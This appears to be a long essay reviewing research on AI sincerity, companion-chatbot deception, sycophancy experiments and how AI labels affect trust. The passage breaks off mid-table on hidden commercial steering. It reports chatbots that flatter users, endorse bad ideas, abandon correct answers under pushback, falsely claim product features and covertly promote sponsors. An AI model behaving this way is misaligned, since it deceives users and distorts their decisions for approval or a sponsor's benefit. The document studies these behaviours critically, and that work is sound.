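The remaining answer is to ask whether the system would tell you unwelcome truths. To pass this test, it must also not invent faults, or a machine that criticised every essay would count as candid. The shopping assistant clearly fails, because after training it usually claimed that the product had the feature when its own information showed the opposite. A system that passes gives you much of what you want from a sincere friend, and you can look for evidence that it passes without deciding whether it has a mind.

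Readiness to say unwelcome things is a poor definition of sincerity, because insincere people can have it and sincere people can lack it. An enemy waiting for a better chance to cheat you will tell you unwelcome truths in the meantime, and so will a spiteful critic, while a loving friend may keep such a truth from a dying man. It is better to define sincerity by present aims. The origin of those aims is a reason for more or less suspicion at the start, but a readiness to say unwelcome things is the evidence that should count most for a user. Someone deciding whether to send an essay to a publisher needs the model to be candid, and whether it also wishes her well matters mostly if she thinks of it as a friend.

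### Deception by appearance

Many people think of AI systems as friends, and some critics argue that the makers of such systems deceive these users. In 2002 Robert Sparrow wrote about robot dogs, which manufacturers had begun to promote as pets. He argued that owners could get much benefit from such a pet only by deluding themselves about what it was, and that it is wrong to design a product that depends on this delusion. Amanda and Noel Sharkey have argued that a robot's appearance can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. They worry most about children and old people, who may overestimate how much a robot understands or cares, or see fewer people because a robot is there.

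Some users who say that a chatbot is conscious or that it cares may know what they are talking to, while others may not. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says such things may have. One is to treat them as true only in imagination, as people do with cartoon characters, because it makes the conversation more enjoyable. A user who does this has not been deceived. But Peters also reports surveys in which most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious, while most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is. The surveys can't show how many participants were merely giving the answer they thought the researchers expected.

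Knowing the facts may not be enough to protect users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, read understanding and empathy into its replies. The paper distinguishes the human-like features that a maker puts into a product, such as a name, a voice or emotional language, from the human-like mind that a user sees in it. This distinction helps in dividing responsibility. Nobody else is responsible when a person sees a face in a cloud, but a company that gives its program a name and has it talk about its feelings has encouraged users to see a mind in it.

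In reply to the critics, John Danaher points out that people judge one another's feelings by behaviour because they have nothing else to go on. He thinks that if a robot consistently behaved like someone who cared about you, you would have the same grounds for treating it as a friend. But behaviour is weaker evidence in the robot's case. A friend who sits with you in hospital is giving up her evening, and no company chose her expression for its effect on you. A companion app trained to sound caring would produce caring words whether or not anything in it cared, so its words are little evidence that it does. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that designers should avoid the problem by making systems that arouse in users only the feelings the systems deserve, which would rule out a program with no feelings begging you to stay.

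The maker of an AI system can be insincere whether or not the system itself can. Peters gives the example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose owners advertise it as an empathetic friend that cares, but state on a help page that it "is not a sentient being". He calls this strategic pretence, in which a company suggests something it doesn't believe to attract users, and stays ready to take it back. The two statements are good evidence that the advertisement doesn't express the company's considered opinion, but weaker evidence that this was planned, since different departments may have written them.

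### Who can betray the user

A user who learns that her AI companion's warmth was a sales technique may well feel betrayed. But someone has betrayed her only if they had a commitment to her, or goodwill that she was counting on.

In a 2020 article on robot betrayal, Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot might deceive. It might mislead you about the outside world, as the shopping assistant did. It might seem to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks, which worries Sparrow and the Sharkeys. Or it might hide a capacity that it has, for example by turning its head away while a camera keeps recording you. Danaher thinks that hiding a capacity is the most serious and deserves to be called betrayal. His reason is persuasive, since someone who confides in a companion relies on it not to be hiding anything that would have stopped her from confiding. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gave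 sincere-sounding advice while following a sponsor's secret instructions would be worse than one that only sounded fonder of its user than it was.

It doesn't follow that the robot is the betrayer. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that current systems have no interests and can't be sanctioned, it is hard to see how such a system could be bound by a commitment. *beyond bullshit* also argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they aren't the kind of moral agents that a real apology requires. A chatbot's "I'm sorry I misled you" may be a useful sign that its next answer will be different, but nobody has taken responsibility for misleading the user.

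Perhaps an AI system speaks for its maker. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared machine speech to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is making the request. The comparison works when an organisation stands behind particular words, as when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. Williams and Bayne object that there is often no such person behind a general chatbot's words, because nobody at the company knew what it would write, let alone meant it.

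*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues that responsibility can't be passed to a chatbot's owners because commitments made in speech are owed to the particular person addressed. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man, "I will never repeat what you told me." No employee has promised him anything. If the company then sells his conversations, he can complain that it broke its privacy policy or the law, but it owes those duties to every customer, while the promise that mattered to him was personal and may not have been made by anyone.

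That is a real loss, but it needn't excuse the company. Evans and colleagues imagine a spokesperson who sincerely repeats a statement that others in her company know to be false. The company has lied even though she hasn't. A company that designs a chatbot to win confidences, knowing that it will exploit them, likewise invites trust that it intends to disappoint, and "betrayal" seems the right word even if no person ever spoke to the victim. Evans and colleagues would divide responsibility for negligent falsehoods according to their cause. The developer would be responsible for a system that didn't aim well enough at the truth, and a client who told the system to mislead people would be responsible for that instruction.

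They would not punish anyone for a falsehood that came from misleading information the system could not feasibly have recognised. Similarly, suppose a developer tests its model for flattery, publishes the results and warns people not to rely on the model for literary judgement. The model still tells a student that her weak novel is ready for publishers, and she spends a year collecting rejections. She has reason to be upset and to stop using the model to judge her writing. But the developer took reasonable care and hid nothing, so nobody has betrayed her if the model is incapable of commitments.

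## How people judge praise and agreement from an AI

People can enjoy praise from a computer even when they know it means nothing. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them either praise the experimenters presented as sincere, praise the participants knew had no connection with their work, or generic comments. Those who got the meaningless praise felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who got generic comments. They reacted much like those who got the supposedly sincere praise.

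The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could have missed quite a large difference between the two kinds of praise. Praise from a 1990s program was also easier to dismiss, because the program couldn't pick out the best paragraph of your essay the way a language model can. Even so, the result shows that "seeing through" flattery can mean several things. Fogg and Nass's participants knew the praise was empty, but they liked it and it raised their opinion of their own work. Someone else might dislike a chatbot's flattery and still follow its advice, or never notice the flattery. Experiments with language models seem to contradict one another because some measured whether people noticed the flattery, some whether they liked it, and others whether it changed what they thought and did.

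### When agreement seems insincere

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. They chose the topic because opinion was evenly divided, with 45% of people in a preliminary survey in favour and 40% against. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half then practised stance adaptation, arguing only for the participant's side, while the others kept presenting both sides. Half of the chatbots in each group also complimented the participant, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest avoided praise and emotion.

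Participants then rated how much they agreed that the chatbot's replies felt artificial, seemed insincere or were a pretence to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot's tone | Kept giving both sides | Shifted to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Stance adaptation made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The evidence about trust is less direct. Sun and Wang estimated how stance adaptation affected trust through perceived authenticity, and found that it lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one.

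They suggest that signs of friendliness can accumulate to the point of arousing suspicion. A user takes agreement alone at face value, especially if she expected it. When compliments accompany it, the chatbot seems to be trying too hard, and she starts to question its motives. She then draws on what she knows about persuasion and reinterprets the earlier agreement as a tactic. Some participants described something like this. In the group with the complimentary, agreeable chatbot, 26 people expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was making good points.

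However, Sun and Wang didn't measure whether suspicion built up in this way, and there are other explanations. Flatterers usually avoid raising objections, so when a chatbot compliments you and then raises some, its compliments are better evidence of candour. That would explain the complimentary chatbots' scores without any build-up of signs. A neutral chatbot that recites advantages and drawbacks whatever you say may seem mechanical. One of the three questions asked whether the replies felt artificial, so such a chatbot would get a low score even from people who didn't think it was insincere.

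The result also needs to be replicated. If tone made no difference to how people responded to the agreement, a contrast this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Judging by the margins of error, neither the fall of 0.48 nor the rise of 0.38 would be convincing by itself. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and politeness and the neutral ones 4.81.

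Warmth without flattery seems to make people slightly more trusting. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show low, moderate or high warmth, and separately varied how competent it seemed. The 58 people in this part of the study, most of them young, talked to every combination and rated each on seven-point scales. The warmest version seemed 1.31 points more human than the least warm, but only 0.60 points more trustworthy. The most competent version scored 2.31 points higher on trust than the least competent, with no clear difference in how human it seemed. Nearly all the benefit of warmth came from the increase from low to moderate.

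Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. They trusted it about half a point more when it showed that it understood their feelings. Claiming to share those feelings made it seem more human but didn't increase trust. Users therefore seem to base their trust mainly on competence, which is sensible if they can judge it. But someone asking about an unfamiliar subject can judge only how competent the answer sounds. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate, so warmth could slightly raise users' trust in a model that deserves less of it.

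### Flattery that goes unnoticed

Users who can't judge an answer may also miss the flattery in it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two programs, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a chatbot that corrected mistakes for the other. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, which gave the chatbots something to agree or disagree with.

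The students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The researchers couldn't distinguish the 5% from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots similar numbers of misguided questions and relied on them about equally often, but unhelpful over-reliance made up 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. For example, one student asked about a problem that the program didn't have. The sycophantic chatbot supplied code to solve it, and the student then spent several rounds failing to get the code to run.

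The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews afterwards, 12 said they had noticed no difference between them, five mentioned only things like formatting or depth of explanation, and the other seven described something like sycophancy. Several students blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open questions. The students did notice some of the harm, since they thought their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot and credited it more with suggesting new ideas. But most didn't attribute the harm to the other chatbot's tendency to agree.

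Bo and colleagues made the contrast between the two chatbots sharper than it would usually be. Before either one replied, another model with access to the solutions identified the student's wrong beliefs for it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't get this help and might have missed some of the errors that the corrective chatbot caught. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreement can do serious harm without being obvious than of how much harm ordinary chatbots do.

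In conversations about politics, people may think a chatbot is unbiased because it agrees with them. Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for their preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants talked to a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the participant's views and others to question them. Participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. People who are sure their opinion is correct can easily make this mistake, because a chatbot that shares it seems to be reporting the facts.

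Many people notice when an AI flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users became suspicious because so many answers began with a word like "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others proposed business ideas that they knew were bad and saw ChatGPT endorse them, or saw it drop a correct answer as soon as they objected. Some showed Claude or Gemini work that ChatGPT had praised, and received criticism.

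Most of these methods depend on comparing the AI's answer with what the user already knows or with another answer to the same question. Bo and colleagues' students could do neither, because they were novices and used each chatbot on a different program. However, the Reddit discussions can't show how common it is to notice flattery, because Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for words related to sycophancy. People who had never noticed flattery would have had no reason to post about it.

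### Trusting an adviser less and following it anyway

Cheng and colleagues measured how often models side with their users and tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In study 3, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones.

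| | Study 2a: imagined quarrel, tone varied | Study 2b: imagined quarrel, supposed source varied | Study 3: real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them, but they were still substantial for one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The researchers didn't follow participants up, so nobody knows how many real quarrels lasted longer because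 of a chatbot.

In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues tested whether people resist flattery better when they think it comes from a machine. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the one they read. People who thought they were reading an AI's reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower. They also trusted the adviser's ability 0.56 points less and its integrity 1.09 points less. Yet a sycophantic reply changed their view of the quarrel about as much as it changed the view of people who thought a person had written it.

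A study of this size could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point, so thinking that the adviser was an AI may have given participants a little protection, but clearly not much. A participant could distrust machines in general and still take a particular reply for a fair verdict on the quarrel, without recognising it as flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in study 2b those who thought their adviser was more objective were more easily swayed. Similarly, in study 2a, people with favourable attitudes to AI became even more convinced that they were in the right.

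Disliking the tone of a reply doesn't seem to protect people from sycophancy either. In study 2a, half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Sycophancy raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less when the style was warm, though the margin of error around this estimate only just excluded zero. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that compliments and agreement together seem insincere. But style made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

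Rathje and colleagues' third experiment helps to explain how a reply can seem less honest but be just as persuasive. Some of the validating and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others gave none. One-sided facts were the main reason people's opinions became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her opinion on immigration is thoughtful, then gives her three true facts that support it and none that count against it. She can dismiss the compliment and still come away with three more reasons to think she is right. To recognize that the facts were one-sided, she would have to notice what the chatbot left out, which is much harder than noticing flattery.

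A chatbot's agreement doesn't always change opinions. Sun and Wang found no overall change in what people thought of driverless cars. Participants whose chatbot took their side were somewhat more likely to keep or strengthen their original opinion (68% to 73%, against 57% to 60% for the others), but on average their opinions didn't strengthen any more than the others' did. Someone with a settled view may learn little from hearing it again. Agreement has more room to influence someone who wonders whether she behaved badly in a quarrel, because she wants a judgment of her behavior.

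### Liking praise or disliking criticism

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies preferred sycophantic advice, even though it was worse for them. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic adviser. In studies 2a and 3, they also trusted that adviser 6% to 9% more. A taste for flattery and a mere dislike of being told off would produce similar ratings.

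The experiments couldn't show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it, because every participant got either approval or disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies after finding that people often read them as approval. Suppose people rated a flattering adviser 5 out of 7 for trust and a critical one 4.5. A score of 5 for a neutral adviser would mean that criticism had lowered trust, while a score of 4.5 would mean that flattery had raised it. Similarly, some of the gap in how far people felt they were in the right may come from criticism making them less sure of themselves.

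Whether criticism lowers trust or praise raises it matters to a developer who wants an honest model that people will use. The developer can try to make the model's criticism more tactful if criticism is the cause, but if praise is the cause, a rival model that flatters its users will have an advantage however tactful the honest model is.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to an answer by including an ordinary model in the comparison. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions. The objective version was told to be respectful, judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. Each of 200 people then discussed three proposals with one of the versions: stricter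 moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Another 198 people each wrote two complaint emails and used one of the versions to improve them.

| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated challenges, in a separate test | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
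| Discussions after which the user was less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in emails, on a scale from 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version of the model, which challenged them, 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic version detectably higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that people prefer sycophantic models in good part because they dislike disagreement.

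This may not be the full explanation. The ordinary model already sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would do so about half the time, so people may already have had as much flattery as they wanted. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so people may have minded how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

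The study's "accuracy-approval gap" compares accuracy on factual questions that participants never saw with ratings from policy discussions, where there may be no correct answer. Nobody in the study chose a false answer over a true one, although the phrase could give the impression that people prefer wrong answers. The versions also had no detectable effect on how often participants changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails. However, the emails were short and simple, and another language model marked them, so the writing test might have missed differences in the quality of the advice.

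One experiment suggests that some people like flattery from chatbots for its own sake. In the fifth experiment of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with about a third if people had no preference, even though they could have avoided criticism by picking the neutral one. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

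Many people in this experiment, then, seem to have wanted company more than advice. Some of the Reddit discussions fit this. People who were isolated or recovering from trauma described ChatGPT's constant validation as supportive, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour and 9.5% expressed negative ones, but these figures are rough because they come from counting emotional words.

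Someone who talks to a chatbot for comfort after a terrible day isn't misled by its flattery if she knows it is flattery. The danger comes when she also wants a verdict from the same conversation. One Reddit user was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so. When the user realised this was flattery, they lost all motivation and gave up the project, with no better idea of whether it had been a good one.

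### Why noticing flattery may not be enough

Noticing flattery might help people resist it, but there is little direct evidence either way. Fogg and Nass's participants knew that the praise they received was meaningless and still thought better of their own work, but they had no important decision to make. The newer experiments didn't warn people that the chatbot would take their side whatever they said. Study 2b told people that they were dealing with an AI, which is a much vaguer warning.

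Bo and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can recognise flattery too late. Seven students described the difference between the chatbots when asked about it afterwards, but two of them had relied too much on the sycophantic one during the task. Knowing about sycophancy in general didn't guarantee that a student would spot it. One said that agreement from chatbots made them "take things with a grain of salt", but noticed no difference between these two and blamed their poor result with the sycophantic one on their own uninformed questions. Another said that people deep in a problem keep going down the same path without noticing. Customers busy choosing a coat overlook a salesperson's motive in much the same way.

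People can also distrust the wrong chatbot. One student was wrongly convinced that a program wasn't overfitting (learning the quirks of its examples instead of general patterns). When the corrective chatbot said it was, the student ignored the advice and later judged the chatbot unreliable. Rathje and colleagues' participants, who thought the chatbots that challenged them were biased, may have made a similar mistake. If people treat disagreement as a sign of bias, telling them to be more sceptical of AI could make them more sceptical of the models that correct them.

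Some people may resist flattery without noticing it. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, even though they were no more likely than others to notice the sycophancy. With 24 participants, this could easily be chance, but habit could also explain it. Two students said they always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the drawbacks of an idea, and someone who does that will get some objections even if she doesn't realize the model is sycophantic.

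Such habits may work better than discounting compliments because they supply what a sycophantic answer leaves out. Noshin and colleagues describe a user who had felt unwell after eating a banana. When the user mentioned the symptoms and asked ChatGPT whether bananas cause allergies, it gave an answer that might put anyone off bananas. Asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas produced a more balanced answer. The second question gave the model less to agree with, but it also left out the symptoms, which would matter if the user had an allergy. A person asking about a quarrel has the same difficulty, since she can't get useful advice without describing what happened, and her description will usually favour her own side. She could ask the chatbot how the other person would tell the story, which the sycophantic replies studied by Cheng and colleagues tended to leave out.

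## How a machine label or a hidden sponsor changes people's judgement

A kind message can mean less to you once you learn that a machine wrote it. Researchers study this with source labels, marking messages as written by a human or by an AI. In many experiments, everyone reads the same text and only the label changes. An AI label usually makes a comforting message seem less caring, but it often has little effect on how persuasive an argument is. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to sell something or change people's minds is different from learning that it is an AI, and people don't always react in the same way.

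### Feeling close to someone who doesn't exist

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students in Germany answer a series of questions online, apparently in exchange with a stranger. Psychologists designed the procedure to make strangers feel close quickly. Some participants made small talk, while others had a "deep talk" about topics such as their most treasured memory. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by real students in a laboratory or by a language model, PaLM 2, in the character of invented students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness.

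In the first study, all 322 participants thought their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (4.48 versus 3.85 on the nine-point scale). The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. After small talk, they felt closer to the real students (4.33 versus 3.82), but this difference could be due to chance.

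The AI's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because opening up to a stranger is risky, while a model faces no such risk. The model also had no experiences to disclose, so the treasured memories that drew participants closer were invented.

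The second study compared 334 people who had a deep talk, including those from the first study. Some believed their partner was an AI, and about half of them were wrong. The right-hand column gives estimates based on the published averages for each label and each kind of author.

| Who wrote the partner's answers | Average closeness, partner labelled human | Average closeness, partner labelled AI |
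|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

The AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 points on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", and the table appears to support this, but the statistical test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was inconclusive. A difference this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time, so it is safer to conclude that the label reduced closeness in general.

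People who thought they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer to it by the end, compared with 1.2 points for people who thought they were talking to a human. Those who thought their partner was an AI also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198. Kleinert and colleagues tried to measure trust too, with a version of the Trust Game, but nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. They had also prepared all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner responded to what a participant had said, whereas a friend or a chatbot would.

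### Comfort from a machine

Experiments on empathy have found a similar effect. An early one, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), found that messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote the replies, but participants rated them as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had written them. The difference in the first study was about a third of a standard deviation. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, by a student, Zhao (2025), repeated that study with 272 people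 and a different model and found a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Even the replies labelled as AI-written were rated above 8 out of 10 on average in Zhao's study.

People may also prefer a human's reply even if they think an AI's is better written. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this finding. When Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human, many participants chose to wait. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, which describes the same research, adds that some were willing to wait just for a human to read what they had written, without replying.

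Merely suspecting that a person used AI can lower people's opinion of the message or its sender. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who believed that a human had replied, but suspected that the human had used AI, found the reply less empathic and supportive. Zhao's smaller study found a tendency in the same direction, but it could easily be due to chance. In a 2023 study by Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, pairs of people chatted using replies suggested by an algorithm. Using the suggestions made people seem more cooperative to their partners, but partners who suspected someone of using them thought worse of that person.

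This suspicion can also fall on people who haven't used AI. If a friend writes you a polished letter after a death in the family, you may wonder whether a chatbot wrote it, and she can't easily prove it didn't. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* quotes a warning that perceived sincerity may start to disappear as people come to assume every message is AI-generated.

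### Effort, feeling or prejudice

People may value an AI's comfort less because it took no effort, because there was no feeling behind it, or because they are prejudiced against machines.

Effort can be a sign of care, since someone who didn't care about you probably wouldn't spend an evening writing to you. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* interprets Rubin and colleagues' results this way. It is a good explanation of why a message is less convincing when the reader suspects AI help. Your friend may feel just as sorry for you, but a letter that took her ten seconds is much weaker evidence of it.

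Other results fit better with the explanation that people think no feeling lies behind an AI's reply. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write some replies that showed understanding, some that shared the participant's feelings and some that expressed care. The label made hardly any difference to replies that showed understanding, but the other two kinds seemed more empathic when participants thought a human had written them. If effort were all that mattered, the human label should also have made the replies that showed understanding seem more empathic, because understanding someone's situation and putting it into words takes a person effort too.

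The belief that an AI feels nothing can also make its support more helpful, because people who hold it have no reason to fear the AI's contempt. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people about support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People were less afraid of being judged when the support came from an AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected less empathy from an AI, so its replies were more likely to exceed their expectations.

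Prejudice against AI should lower people's opinion of almost anything it produces, and some results fit that pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label made medical advice seem less reliable and less empathic, each by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. A label that named both a human and an AI lowered both ratings just as much. The idea that an AI lacks feeling can't easily explain why its advice seemed less reliable. But people found the advice equally easy to understand whatever the label, so they didn't rate it lower on everything. Someone who has heard that chatbots make medical mistakes may also trust their advice less without being prejudiced.

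In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to other people's experiences. They preferred the AI's replies to those of humans, including trained crisis responders, and knowing who had written each reply didn't reverse this preference. However, the AI and the humans had written different replies, so better writing may have outweighed a penalty for the AI label. The participants were also judging comfort meant for someone else, and people who need comfort themselves may judge it differently.

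*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the preference for human empathy reflects human-centred attitudes, which could change. It notes that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't believe in it. That is a fair point about whether empathy does a person good, but the child in this example is wrong about what the parent feels, while a user who doubts a chatbot's sympathy may be right.

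A lack of feeling seems to explain most of the results about comfort, and a lack of effort explains why people dislike it when a friend uses AI to help write a message. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that a person spent an hour choosing the right message from dozens written by an AI, and others that a person wrote her own message in ten seconds. If participants found the first message more sincere, they would be responding more to effort than to who wrote the words.

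### Why an argument survives the label

An AI label may make people doubt a speaker's sincerity without making the speaker less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of labels on persuasion with 1,601 Americans. Each read an AI-written case for one of four policies that people seldom discuss, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, told that the author was a human policy expert, or told nothing about the author.

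The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. Messages with the human label raised support about one point more than those with the AI label, which could also be chance. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the lack of a clear effect wasn't simply due to disbelief. The labels also made no clear difference to how accurate the messages seemed.

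Comfort depends more on the speaker's sincerity than argument does. "I'm so sorry, I know how much she meant to you" is valuable mainly as evidence of what someone feels, so it loses most of its value if nobody feels it. But three good reasons to pay student athletes remain good reasons whoever wrote them, and you can weigh them without knowing whether the writer believes them. An AI label makes people doubt that the speaker means what it says, but gives them much less reason to doubt that what it says is true. This may be why participants in Cheng and colleagues' study 2b trusted an adviser less when they thought it was an AI, yet its verdict on their quarrel swayed them about as much.

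If this explanation is right, a label should reduce belief more when people have to take the source's word for something. They often have to do this with headlines, which seldom give reasons. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with 4,976 people in which the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Readers assumed that the AI had worked without human involvement. Similarly, a picture of an event is evidence only if the event took place in front of a camera. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

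However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message are an unreliable guide to whether it changes their minds. That objection applies less to a study of 554 people described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, which found that discussing COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model weakened participants' belief in them more if they thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite similar research that found no clear difference.

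Their own result also has limits. Both labels described the author as an expert, which may have reassured people who would otherwise have distrusted an AI. Participants probably had no strong opinions about the policies, and the data come from 2024, when people had less experience of AI. The researchers could also have missed a difference of a point or two, which could still matter in a close election.

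### Steering that users don't notice

People can learn from a label that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer shoppers without their noticing. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers treated a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

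Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. To get the detection score, they calculated the share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, counted people who noticed nothing as zero, and averaged the results.

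| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
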